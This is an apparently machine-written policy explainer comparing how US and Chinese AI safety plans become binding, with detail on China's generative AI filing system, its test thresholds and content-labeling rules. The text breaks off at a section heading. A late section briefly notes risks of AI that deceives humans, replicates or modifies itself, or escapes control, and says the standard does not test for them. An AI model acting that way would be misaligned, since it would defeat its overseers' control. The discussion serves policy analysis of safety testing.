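# How the United States and China turn AI safety plans into binding requirements

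## Safety plans and what makes a requirement binding

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence systems, and both governments publish national plans for AI. The plans deal mainly with growth, such as research funding, chips, electricity, and the spread of AI through offices and factories. They also contain safety promises, including testing powerful models for dangerous abilities and improving the review of chatbots before launch. These promises create no new duties for AI companies until a public body gives them legal force, and many never receive it.

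A binding requirement has legal authority behind it, a named party who must meet it, and a consequence that a public body can impose if that party fails to comply. A rule under which a regulator may fine a chatbot provider for launching without a review has all three, while the statement "Developers should test their models" has none.

### The documents that carry the promises

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. President Trump had ordered it six months earlier in Executive Order 14179, and three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The plan makes about a hundred recommendations to federal agencies, many of which name the agency that should lead. The *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws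 and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government. Companies can ignore the plan without breaking the law, and only the White House can hold agencies to it.

China's nearest equivalent is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually shortened to the AI+ Opinions. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on August 26, 2025, and addressed it to every provincial government and ministry, with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, as coordinator. Its headline targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

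On paper the two documents have similar force, since both set priorities for officials and neither creates a duty for companies. Officials probably treat them differently. *China's New AI Plan*, an analysis in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how ambitious provincial officials study a State Council text for hints about what Beijing will reward, whereas the American plan's drafters still have to bargain with agencies that may not share their views. The analysis also finds the American plan much more exact about which bureaucratic procedures to use, and makes no prediction about which government will get further. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* (Lucero, 2019) had already warned against taking Beijing's AI declarations at their word without looking at the institutions that have to carry them out.

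The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is a diplomatic document that places no duty on Chinese firms. Its thirteen points are addressed to "all parties", meaning foreign governments, international organizations, companies and citizens. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Chinese ministries added two more texts of this kind on July 17, 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) covers an action plan from the NDRC and other departments, and CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* covers one on ethics that the industry ministry helped to guide.

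The fullest Chinese list of AI dangers comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, a second in 2025 and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft the latest version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI. The framework sorts risks into those inside the technology, those that arise in its use and those that spill over into society, then pairs them with countermeasures for developers, service providers and users. The new version devotes more space to AI agents and loss of control.

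Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter analysis of the second version, describes the yearly updates as CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy through the committee's technical expertise.

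### How much of the plans concerns safety

Safety is a small part of both national plans. The American plan has thirty policy headings, of which eight, on a generous count, deal with risks from AI systems: interpretability and control, evaluations, deepfakes in court, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, secure design, incident response, national-security testing of the most capable models, and biosecurity. Even these policies are often meant to make AI easier to use. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in its recap that the White House ties interpretability research to the difficulty of relying on unpredictable systems in national security work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, judged the plan more favorably and identified six areas in which its policies would increase oversight or reduce risk. Both readings fit the text, which contains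 oversight items but many more about building faster.

The AI+ Opinions address the risks of AI itself only in the last of their fourteen numbered items and a few words of the item before it. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who took part in the drafting, told an interviewer that the drafters agreed throughout that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk", in ChinaTalk's translation. The Global AI Governance Action Plan covers safety in the tenth of its thirteen points. The American plan, which instructs domestic agencies, contrasts much less with the AI+ Opinions than with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which appeals to foreigners. Commentators who compare the American plan with the Global AI Governance Action Plan tend to find a sharp contrast. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, for example, contrasts Washington's deregulation with Beijing's talk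 of common norms and a widely recognized safety framework.

The table quotes each government on nine safety commitments, or the closest equivalent. Where both governments have an entry, the two sometimes match only loosely.

| Subject | White House, July 2025 | Chinese wording | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of generative AI services before launch | No item | "Optimize AI-related security assessment and filing management systems" | State Council |
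| Marking and tracing AI-generated content | "a formal guideline and a companion voluntary forensic benchmark" | "explore traceability management systems for AI services" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Companion chatbots and minors | No item | "情感依赖与操纵" (emotional dependence and manipulation), named as a risk | TC260 |
| State and local rules | "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation" | "tailor implementation to local conditions" | State Council |
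| Government purchasing | "objective and free from top-down ideological bias" | "give full play to the role of policies on government funding and procurement" | State Council |
| Testing of advanced models | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" | "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| AI agents and loss of control | "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" | TC260 |
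| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | "Create enforcement mechanisms for this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation" | No item in the AI+ Opinions or the Global AI Governance Action Plan | None |
| A national AI law | No item | "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI" | State Council |

Most of the verbs are noncommittal, such as "explore," "optimize" and "advance." DNA screening is the exception, because the White House explicitly objected to a voluntary scheme.

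In the row on companion chatbots, the rule came before the plan, the reverse of the expected order. In August 2025 the State Council listed companionship among the AI applications it wanted developers to build faster. On April 10, 2026, CAC and four other agencies issued national measures on chatbots that simulate human relationships. A blog at the University of Cologne called the measures the first dedicated national regulation of their kind. The committee's phrase about emotional dependence, which in version 3.0 concerns robots and other embodied AI, came five months after the measures.

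### Which instruments bind, and whom

After the Constitution, the strongest legal instrument in the United States is a statute, which Congress passes and the president normally signs. A statute can impose duties on anyone and set fines or prison terms. The White House plan cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a statute on sexually explicit deepfakes of people who did not consent.

An agency rule ranks one level below a statute. An agency may write a rule only where a statute gives it power over the subject, and it normally must first publish a draft and respond to public comments. A final rule binds companies much as a statute does, although a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond its power.

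Executive orders rank below rules for most purposes. The president uses them to direct federal agencies, and an order binds private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the executive. The next president can revoke it, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, then the main federal text on AI safety.

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, is narrower still. It tells agencies how to use and buy AI, and it affects companies through the terms of their government contracts. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, comes last. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The White House recommended that NIST delete the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate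 change, but doing so would not change any company's legal duties.

China also ranks its legal instruments. Laws passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, or its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council and then departmental rules from ministries and bodies such as CAC. Most of China's binding national requirements written specifically for AI are departmental rules, including those on recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis" or synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023). English-language writers generally call these rules "regulations", which hides their rank. The rank matters because a ministry can impose only warnings and modest fines on its own authority. For heavier penalties, it has to rely on a law, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

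China also issues national standards alongside its laws and regulations. A GB standard is mandatory and a GB/T standard is recommended, though a recommended standard carries more weight once a rule refers to it or an official uses it in a review. Policy opinions such as AI+ place no legal duty on companies. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how laws, standards and sector rules interact, using autonomous driving and financial AI as cases, and traces a path from local pilot projects to national standards.

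A document's formal legal rank is a worse guide to practice in China than in the United States. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that policy often overrides law there, especially where the law is vague, because agencies and courts answer to the party leadership. Zhang's example is the offshore holding structure through which Chinese internet companies raised foreign capital despite limits on foreign investment. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law would have tightened control. The final 2019 law left the subject out, and investors took that as permission. Zhang adds that a higher-ranking law is a more credible signal because more powerful people had to agree to it. So a State Council opinion may get officials to act faster than a departmental rule, while a national law would give companies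 better evidence of which policies will last.

### A five-step scale

A commitment can stand at any of five steps.

1. **Plan statement.** A government puts an intention in writing.
2. **Guidance.** An official body publishes advice or a recommended standard in enough detail to follow, and ignoring it carries no official penalty.
3. **Condition of access.** A company must comply to get a filing number, a contract, a grant or a market, even if no law orders it directly.
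4. **Legal duty.** A law or rule orders a named party to comply and sets a consequence.
5. **Enforced duty.** A public body has imposed that consequence on someone.

Only the last two meet the definition of a binding requirement.

To take an example outside AI, the goal of reducing battery fires in electric scooters could become an enforced requirement in five steps. First, a transport ministry writes the goal into a five-year plan. Second, the national standards body publishes a voluntary test in which a laboratory overcharges and punctures the battery. Third, a city lets rental companies put scooters on its streets only if the batteries have passed, though manufacturers who sell only to private owners can still skip the test. Fourth, the legislature bans the sale of scooters with untested batteries and sets a fine. Fifth, inspectors fine the first importer who breaks the ban.

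Real commitments may skip steps or go backward. The city could have written its own test before the standards body had one, and a later legislature could repeal the ban. The scale also measures only legal status, so a trivial duty that inspectors enforce ranks higher than a demanding standard that most companies follow by choice.

A safety plan can call for a binding requirement without creating one. The White House recommended that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their orders. The recommendation described a condition of access, but when it was published it was still only a statement in a plan.

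### Why some promises become rules

Scholars have offered several overlapping explanations for why some commitments become binding. The simplest is existing legal authority. An agency can act at once if it already has the power, but otherwise it must wait for the legislature. The American plan reflects this limit by telling agencies to weigh a state's AI laws in funding decisions "consistent with applicable law". *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found that Chinese regulators save effort by reusing their tools. For the 2021 rule, CAC built an online registry where developers disclose how they train and deploy their algorithms, and the 2022 rule and 2023 draft required filings to the same registry. If authority is what counts, commitments that fit an existing power or tool should become binding first, whatever their importance for safety.

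A rival explanation is political priority. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event raises a problem, the problem is defined according to the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, scholars, journalists and companies debate solutions, and the bureaucracy writes the rule. Issues move back and forth between the layers. Deepfakes followed this path, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced how face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention and then occupied regulators between 2017 and 2020. Sheehan considers control over information the overriding goal of the early rules, but he found little sign that Xi personally directed them.

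Zhang draws a harsher conclusion from similar facts. The Chinese state makes policy for the AI industry but is also its investor, supplier and customer, and American chip controls have made it even less willing to slow its own companies down. Zhang therefore expects the state to control information strictly, treat everything else leniently, and act decisively on other dangers only once they are obvious, which could be too late. While Sheehan wants foreign readers to take the rules' specific requirements seriously, Zhang thinks the 2023 measures on generative AI protect the public very little and serve mainly to show investors that the state backs the industry. Regular fines for harms unrelated to political content would be evidence against Zhang's view.

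Once the political decisions are made, the outcome may depend on agency staff and their skill. When CAC officials first met companies about their algorithm filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff resorted to metaphors. Sheehan treats such meetings as an awkward but probably necessary stage in which regulators learn whom to hire and what to ask. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made a related argument in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American agencies between 1862 and 1928. Carpenter argues that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won room to start their own programs because they had built expertise and a reputation for it among many groups of supporters, while the Interior Department had not and stayed weak. By that logic, the autonomy of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation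 (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests advanced models, would depend on its reputation for good testing. The White House has recommended that CAISI and other agencies prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

A checkpoint, where a company needs an agency's approval to proceed, gives even a modest agency leverage. Zhang describes China's security assessment for generative AI services that can shape public opinion as a licensing requirement, because a provider has to pass it before launch. Since officials can withhold approval, companies have a strong reason to follow their guidance even when no law requires it. American agencies have other kinds of checkpoints, in contracts, research grants and export licenses. A commitment attached to one of these should reach step three quickly but may then stay there, because the agency already has most of what it wants.

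Industry opposition works against binding requirements. The White House drew on it in the first recommended action of its plan, which invites businesses to name the federal regulations that hinder them. Chinese companies lobby as well. Tencent, the internet company, popularized the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the term ended up in the title of the rule. In April 2023 CAC proposed that the output of generative AI be "true and accurate", a standard that no developer of language models could meet. After a lively public debate, the final measures that July were, in Sheehan's words, "significantly less restrictive". It is hard to tell whether the companies brought about the change, because the government wanted a strong AI industry and had its own reasons to soften the text. A case in which companies asked for something the leadership did not already want would be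 better evidence of their influence.

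## China's filing system for generative AI services

CAC softened its generative AI measures in July 2023 but kept one demanding requirement. A company that offers a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public must assess the service's safety and file it with the regulator. This system was already running when the State Council promised in 2025 to "optimize" it, so the rule again came before the plan. The US plan has no matching item, and the United States has not reached the first step of the scale on this commitment, although federal testing of the most advanced models has developed separately.

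### From the interim measures to a national standard

CAC and six other central government agencies, including the NDRC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies or universities that build models without offering them to the public.

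Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase from older internet rules that officials read broadly. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms in CAC's existing registry. The article does not specify what the assessment should contain.

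Officials worked out the procedure before writing it into a rule. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, describes the procedure based on interviews with Chinese lawyers who were guiding companies through filings in the spring of 2024. (SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of very large models.) "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers said. The older algorithm registry required little, and providers of recommendation algorithms could file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, CAC added a second, much harder procedure, which lawyers call large model filing and which includes official tests before launch. Companies typically complete the algorithm filing first and then, if their product is open to the public, the model filing.

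In February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) set out what the assessment covers. A provider should check its service against the document's list of requirements and submit the assessment report when it files. If a company assesses itself, the report needs signatures from its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment.

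The committee spent the following year turning the technical document into a national standard, which ranks higher. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, came out on April 25, 2025 and took effect on November 1. Its main thresholds match those of the 2024 document. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek belonged to the drafting group, so some of the companies that must pass the test helped write it. State bodies also took part, including CNCERT/CC (the national internet emergency center) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

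### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so it has no legal force of its own. Its body contains only two of the main test numbers, the 5 percent limit on bad material in a data source and the 90 percent pass mark for a model's answers. The question bank sizes, the refusal rates and the other pass marks for training data are in an appendix labeled "for reference", which makes them weaker still on paper.

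Companies follow all of them because of the filing. Article 17 makes the assessment a legal duty without defining it. GB/T 45654 states in its introduction that it supports "filing and registration management" and that oversight departments can use it as a reference. Reviewers therefore have a ready reason to send back a report that falls short of the standard, and a provider cannot lawfully open its service to the public without a filing number. On the five-step scale, the duty to assess and file is at step four, a legal duty, and the standard's thresholds are at step three, a condition of access.

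Reviewers can also demand more than the standard does. NetEase, an internet company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial CAC offices often expect higher scores, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft. The draft called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a 95 percent refusal rate for forbidden questions, while NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase has a financial interest in making filing look difficult, but its advice is consistent with the lawyers' description of several rounds of official testing on top of the filing company's own report.

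Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing system amounts to licensing. Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made registration work like licensing. The interviews with lawyers support Sheehan's reading for public chatbots and image generators. Zhang's description better fits the older algorithm filing, which the lawyers considered largely a formality.

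### A filing from start to finish

Guangzhou's municipal government explains the procedure in an undated guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A filing goes through six steps.

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and collects a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It tests its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
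4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service falls short, the company changes the model or the paperwork and submits again. If it passes, the office sends the file to CAC in Beijing.
6. CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. A service that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start the filing again.

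The filing package includes the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also has to describe its training data and content moderation. It provides one set of test accounts with its extra moderation layer on and another with it off, so officials can see what the model produces without that filter.

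Registration is a simpler process than filing, for apps that call an already filed model through an API (a programming interface). The developer applies to the provincial office and receives a registration number instead of a filing number. No safety assessment report is needed, presumably because the underlying model has already been assessed.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail the filing process, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The technology news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024 and estimated that about 45 percent had filed successfully, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

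Once a service has its filing number, the provider must repeat its in-house assessment after "important" updates to the model. The standard does not define "important", which matters because the industry updates its models every few months.

### The tests, with a worked example

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion and separatism or promoting terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven harm individuals, for example by defaming them or exposing private information. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

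Before collecting training data, the provider samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result by hand and with software.

The provider also writes three sets of questions to test the model itself and updates them at least monthly. The first set has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse. The third has at least 500 questions that it must not refuse, which must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs" as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A provider therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot block every question about politics.

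Take an imaginary company in Guangzhou with a text chatbot, trained on 20 million documents. Its first assessment might look like this.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Company's first result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web forum as a data source | No fixed size | At most 5% bad material | 70 of 1,000 pages bad (7%) | Source rejected |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 3,880 clean (97%) | Pass |
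| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 1.95 of 2 million clean (97.5%) | Fail |
| Answers to risk questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 930 clean (93%) | Pass |
| Answers to risk questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 915 clean (91.5%) | Pass |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 280 refused (93.3%) | Fail |
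| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) | Pass |

The company filters its data again until the data passes the software check, then trains the model to refuse more often. The model now refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions (97 percent), but it also refuses 21 of the 300 acceptable ones, above the limit of 15. After another round of training, it refuses 288 forbidden questions and 13 acceptable ones, which meets every written threshold. If the provincial office expects NetEase's 97 percent, the model still has to refuse three more forbidden questions.

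Chance affects the results when samples are this small. A model that would refuse 95 percent of all such questions passes a 300-question test only a little more than half the time. That alone gives a company reason to aim above the official mark.

The standard's 90 percent pass mark, which allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, is stricter than it looks because it applies to the model's output before any filtering. Providers must also screen user input with keyword lists and classifiers, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

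The paperwork on training data deserves less trust than the output tests. An official with a test account can catch a bad answer in minutes, but checking a company's claims about its data means going through records that the company keeps. Developers also run the assessments themselves, and according to industry insiders almost none hire the outside agencies that the rules allow. Several lawyers thought the requirements to trace data sources were hard to enforce, and L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argued that companies could hide data that breaks the rules. CSET's translators expressed a similar doubt about the standard's stricter measures because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

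### How many services have gone through it

CAC published its latest count on November 20, 2026, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. By October 31, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered. Of these, 133 services filed and 224 apps or functions registered in September and October. The new filings included three services that run on phones and one companion service, a type of chatbot with its own rules.

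The totals have grown fast. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, an entry in a database of technology rules, gives 302 filings and 105 registrations at the end of 2024. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives 439 and 233 by the middle of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in half a year while filings rose by 45%. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 72 new filings and 49 new registrations in March and April 2026.

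In *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), the local news site Qianlong (千龙网) put Beijing's total at 325 filed services on October 28, about a quarter of the national figure.

These numbers are small compared with the size of the industry. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report that counted 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields, and more than 700 million users of generative AI by June. A robot maker or a company that sells software only to factories may have nothing to file, so the gap is not a measure of evasion. Some companies probably do not realize they have to file. Two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, 朱 and 吕 (2026), write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that businesses are adding language models to customer service, marketing and office tools, and that the question of whether they may launch straight away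 is underestimated.

### App stores as a second checkpoint

A provider that has filed must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page. Anyone, including app store operators, can check the number against CAC's public list.

Apple has started to collect this information itself through a compliance page in App Store Connect, the site where developers submit apps, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page covers apps in mainland China with features such as chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and they have until January 31, 2027, to provide it for existing apps. Those that rely on another company's technology may also have to upload an authorization or a usage agreement. For features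 that need a safety assessment, Apple accepts records of the assessment.

App stores have enforced Chinese AI rules before. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. Two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023), describe the episode in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

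For a small developer, the app store may be a more effective checkpoint than the provincial office. The office has to discover an unfiled app before it can act, while the store sees every app submitted to it. The store can also refuse an app without a hearing or a formal penalty. Apple's new page appeared only in November, so it cannot have caused the jump in registrations in September and October, but it will probably increase later registrations.

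### Who does the reviewing

Provincial CAC offices handle much of the process. In 2024, some of the lawyers believed these offices ran their own tests, while others thought they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Practice may have varied by province. The Guangzhou guide makes clear that the provincial office in Guangdong does the testing. The lawyers also reported that CAC had outsourced tests to agencies, which they did not identify.

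A tender from Shanghai's CAC office (上海网信办), *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, describes such a contract in unusual detail. The contract ran until November 20, 2026, and required at least 28 safety assessments, covering news services and other new online products as well as generative AI. The contractor also had to supply tools for testing models and monitor services already online at least six times. The tender required a team of ten or more, with at least two senior and three mid-level engineers, under a manager with a master's degree and experience of similar projects. At least two people had to work on site, for a minimum of 12 person-months in total. Their work included answering telephone questions about filing and helping companies fill in their forms.

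This contractor works alongside the office's own employees, whose number the tender does not give. Still, a minimum of 28 assessments is a modest amount of outside help for one of China's main technology centers. The job description calls for experience with blockchain, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and for people who can coordinate and communicate, but not for biologists or specialists in offensive hacking.

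Less is known about the second, central review in Beijing. CNCERT/CC is the technical body with the best-documented ties to CAC, because it helped draft both the 2024 document and the national standard and hosts CAC's website. It is uncertain whether its engineers also test models for the central review.

According to one lawyer, CAC was already struggling with the number of filings in 2024 and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the procedure and lower companies' costs. CAC had completed 190 filings by then, and the total has since grown more than sixfold. The registration route has reduced some of the workload by leaving apps built on filed models to the provinces.

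Local governments also help companies prepare. In late 2025 Shanghai's Xuhui district offered up to 1.25 million yuan, roughly $175,000, for a contractor to train local AI firms, coach them through filing and registration, and test their algorithms regularly. The stated aim of the tender, 上海市徐汇区新型工业化推进办公室's *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), is that every company that should file does so. The district is thus paying to prepare companies for a review that another government office sets, and it has an industrial reason to want them to pass.

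### Penalties for skipping the filing

The interim measures contain no fines of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, an agency may issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the agency may order it to suspend the service. For services that reach Chinese users from abroad, Article 20 lets CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service. Missing labels on AI-generated content are penalized under separate rules.

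Regulators do act against unfiled services, often mildly. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the safety evaluation, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). The regulator considered the omission a cybersecurity risk. Article 21 does not list a summons as a penalty, so this case alone does not bring the filing duty to step five of the scale. But it shows that local officials look for unfiled services, even when the service is an app rather than a large model.

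For most companies, a warning probably matters less than losing access to the market. A company loses its customers at once if its chatbot has to leave the app stores, and it falls months behind its competitors if the chatbot has to wait for another round of provincial tests.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Critics argue that the system mainly checks whether chatbots stay within the Communist Party's limits on speech. Bit Wise concluded that in the draft standard, "political censorship is the bottom line". The lawyers all expected the officials' own tests to center on content control.

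The numbers in the final standard partly support this. The blocked-keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, but it has to cover only the "core values" and discrimination groups, with at least 200 keywords for each "core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions that a model must refuse come from the same two groups. In the 2,000-question bank, the minimum quotas add up to 1,130 questions, and 850 of those are for the 17 risks in these two groups.

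But the "core values" group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which American companies screen for too. The nine kinds of discrimination are guaranteed 450 questions, compared with 400 for the eight "core values" risks. CSET drew a similar distinction when it introduced its translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Many countries recognize algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as risks, whereas the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's censored internet.

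As written, the output test is a weak political filter because it sets one pass mark for all 31 risks together and no minimum for each. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on separatism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that failed only those 25 would score 97.5 percent and pass. Officials have to catch such a model with their own tests, whose content is secret.

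Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it could copy itself and escape control. None of the standard's 31 risks covers these abilities. The listed risk "promotion of terrorism" concerns what a text advocates, so neutral instructions for growing a pathogen would not obviously count. The cybersecurity requirements, such as checking for hidden backdoors and monitoring for malicious inputs, protect the service from attackers but don't measure how much the model could help an attacker.

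The 2024 technical document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for these risks. The draft and final versions of the national standard both omit these warnings.

The testing method would also need to change. The standard relies on single questions and answers and does not require testers to try to talk the model out of its refusals, although a separate 2024 standard on machine learning covers resistance to adversarial attacks. Allowing one bad answer in ten can work for insults or pornography when a filter backs up the model, but it makes little sense for weapons, where a single useful answer might be enough to cause harm.

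Some see the filing system as a base for wider safety testing because many of the necessary mechanisms already exist. Bit Wise called a licensing system "potentially also a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks". Officials already get access to a model before its launch, including accounts without the extra moderation layer, and they can withhold the filing number until the developer fixes a problem. Because Article 17 does not define the assessment, TC260 could add a weapons test by revising a standard, without waiting for the legislature. The committee's safety framework already covers loss of control.

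This reply is right about the legal tools, which no American agency has for consumer chatbots. It is weaker on where the rules are heading, because the committee removed the passage on extreme risks when it could have added tests to it. CAC would also need specialists from laboratories or other ministries, because teams that check hundreds of chatbots a year for forbidden content cannot judge whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon. Sorting filings by risk, as CAC was reportedly considering in 2024, would help reviewers concentrate on the few models capable enough to be dangerous.

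The filing system's scope is a harder limit than the quality of its test. The interim measures exempt models that developers do not offer to the public, so a laboratory could use a highly capable system internally for months without filing anything. A better test would not apply to that system unless CAC also rewrote Article 2, which contains the exemption.

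## Labels on AI-generated content

A company that files a chatbot or a video generator in China must also explain how it will label the content the service produces. Unlike the filing duty, the labeling duty also applies to video platforms, app stores and ordinary users. CAC has penalized companies for violating the labeling duty, which puts that duty at step five of the scale. The US federal government has only voluntary guidance on labels, plus a duty to remove one kind of harmful image. California requires AI developers to mark their output.

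### From the deep synthesis rules to a mandatory standard

China's labeling requirement began with the deep synthesis rules, which CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security issued in November 2022 and which took effect on January 10, 2023. Article 16 required providers to embed a mark that would not interfere with the use of the content. Article 17 required a conspicuous label on output that might mislead the public, such as cloned voices or swapped faces. The rules set no common format, so one company's software could not reliably read another's marks.

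The same agencies and the National Radio and Television Administration filled the gap on March 14, 2025, with labeling measures, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A CAC official said in a statement carried by zgm.cn that the measures fill in the labeling requirements of earlier departmental rules. The national standard GB 45438-2025 came out at almost the same time, and Article 11 of the measures requires providers to follow it. The measures and the standard both took effect on September 1, 2025. Unlike GB/T 45654, the chatbot testing standard, GB 45438 is mandatory in its own right.

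The measures distinguish visible labels, which users can easily notice, from hidden labels in the file's data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets the format of both. A visible text label has to mention AI and state that the content is generated or synthetic. On images and video, the height of its characters must be at least 5 percent of the length of the picture's shortest side. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code.

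### One video from creation to upload

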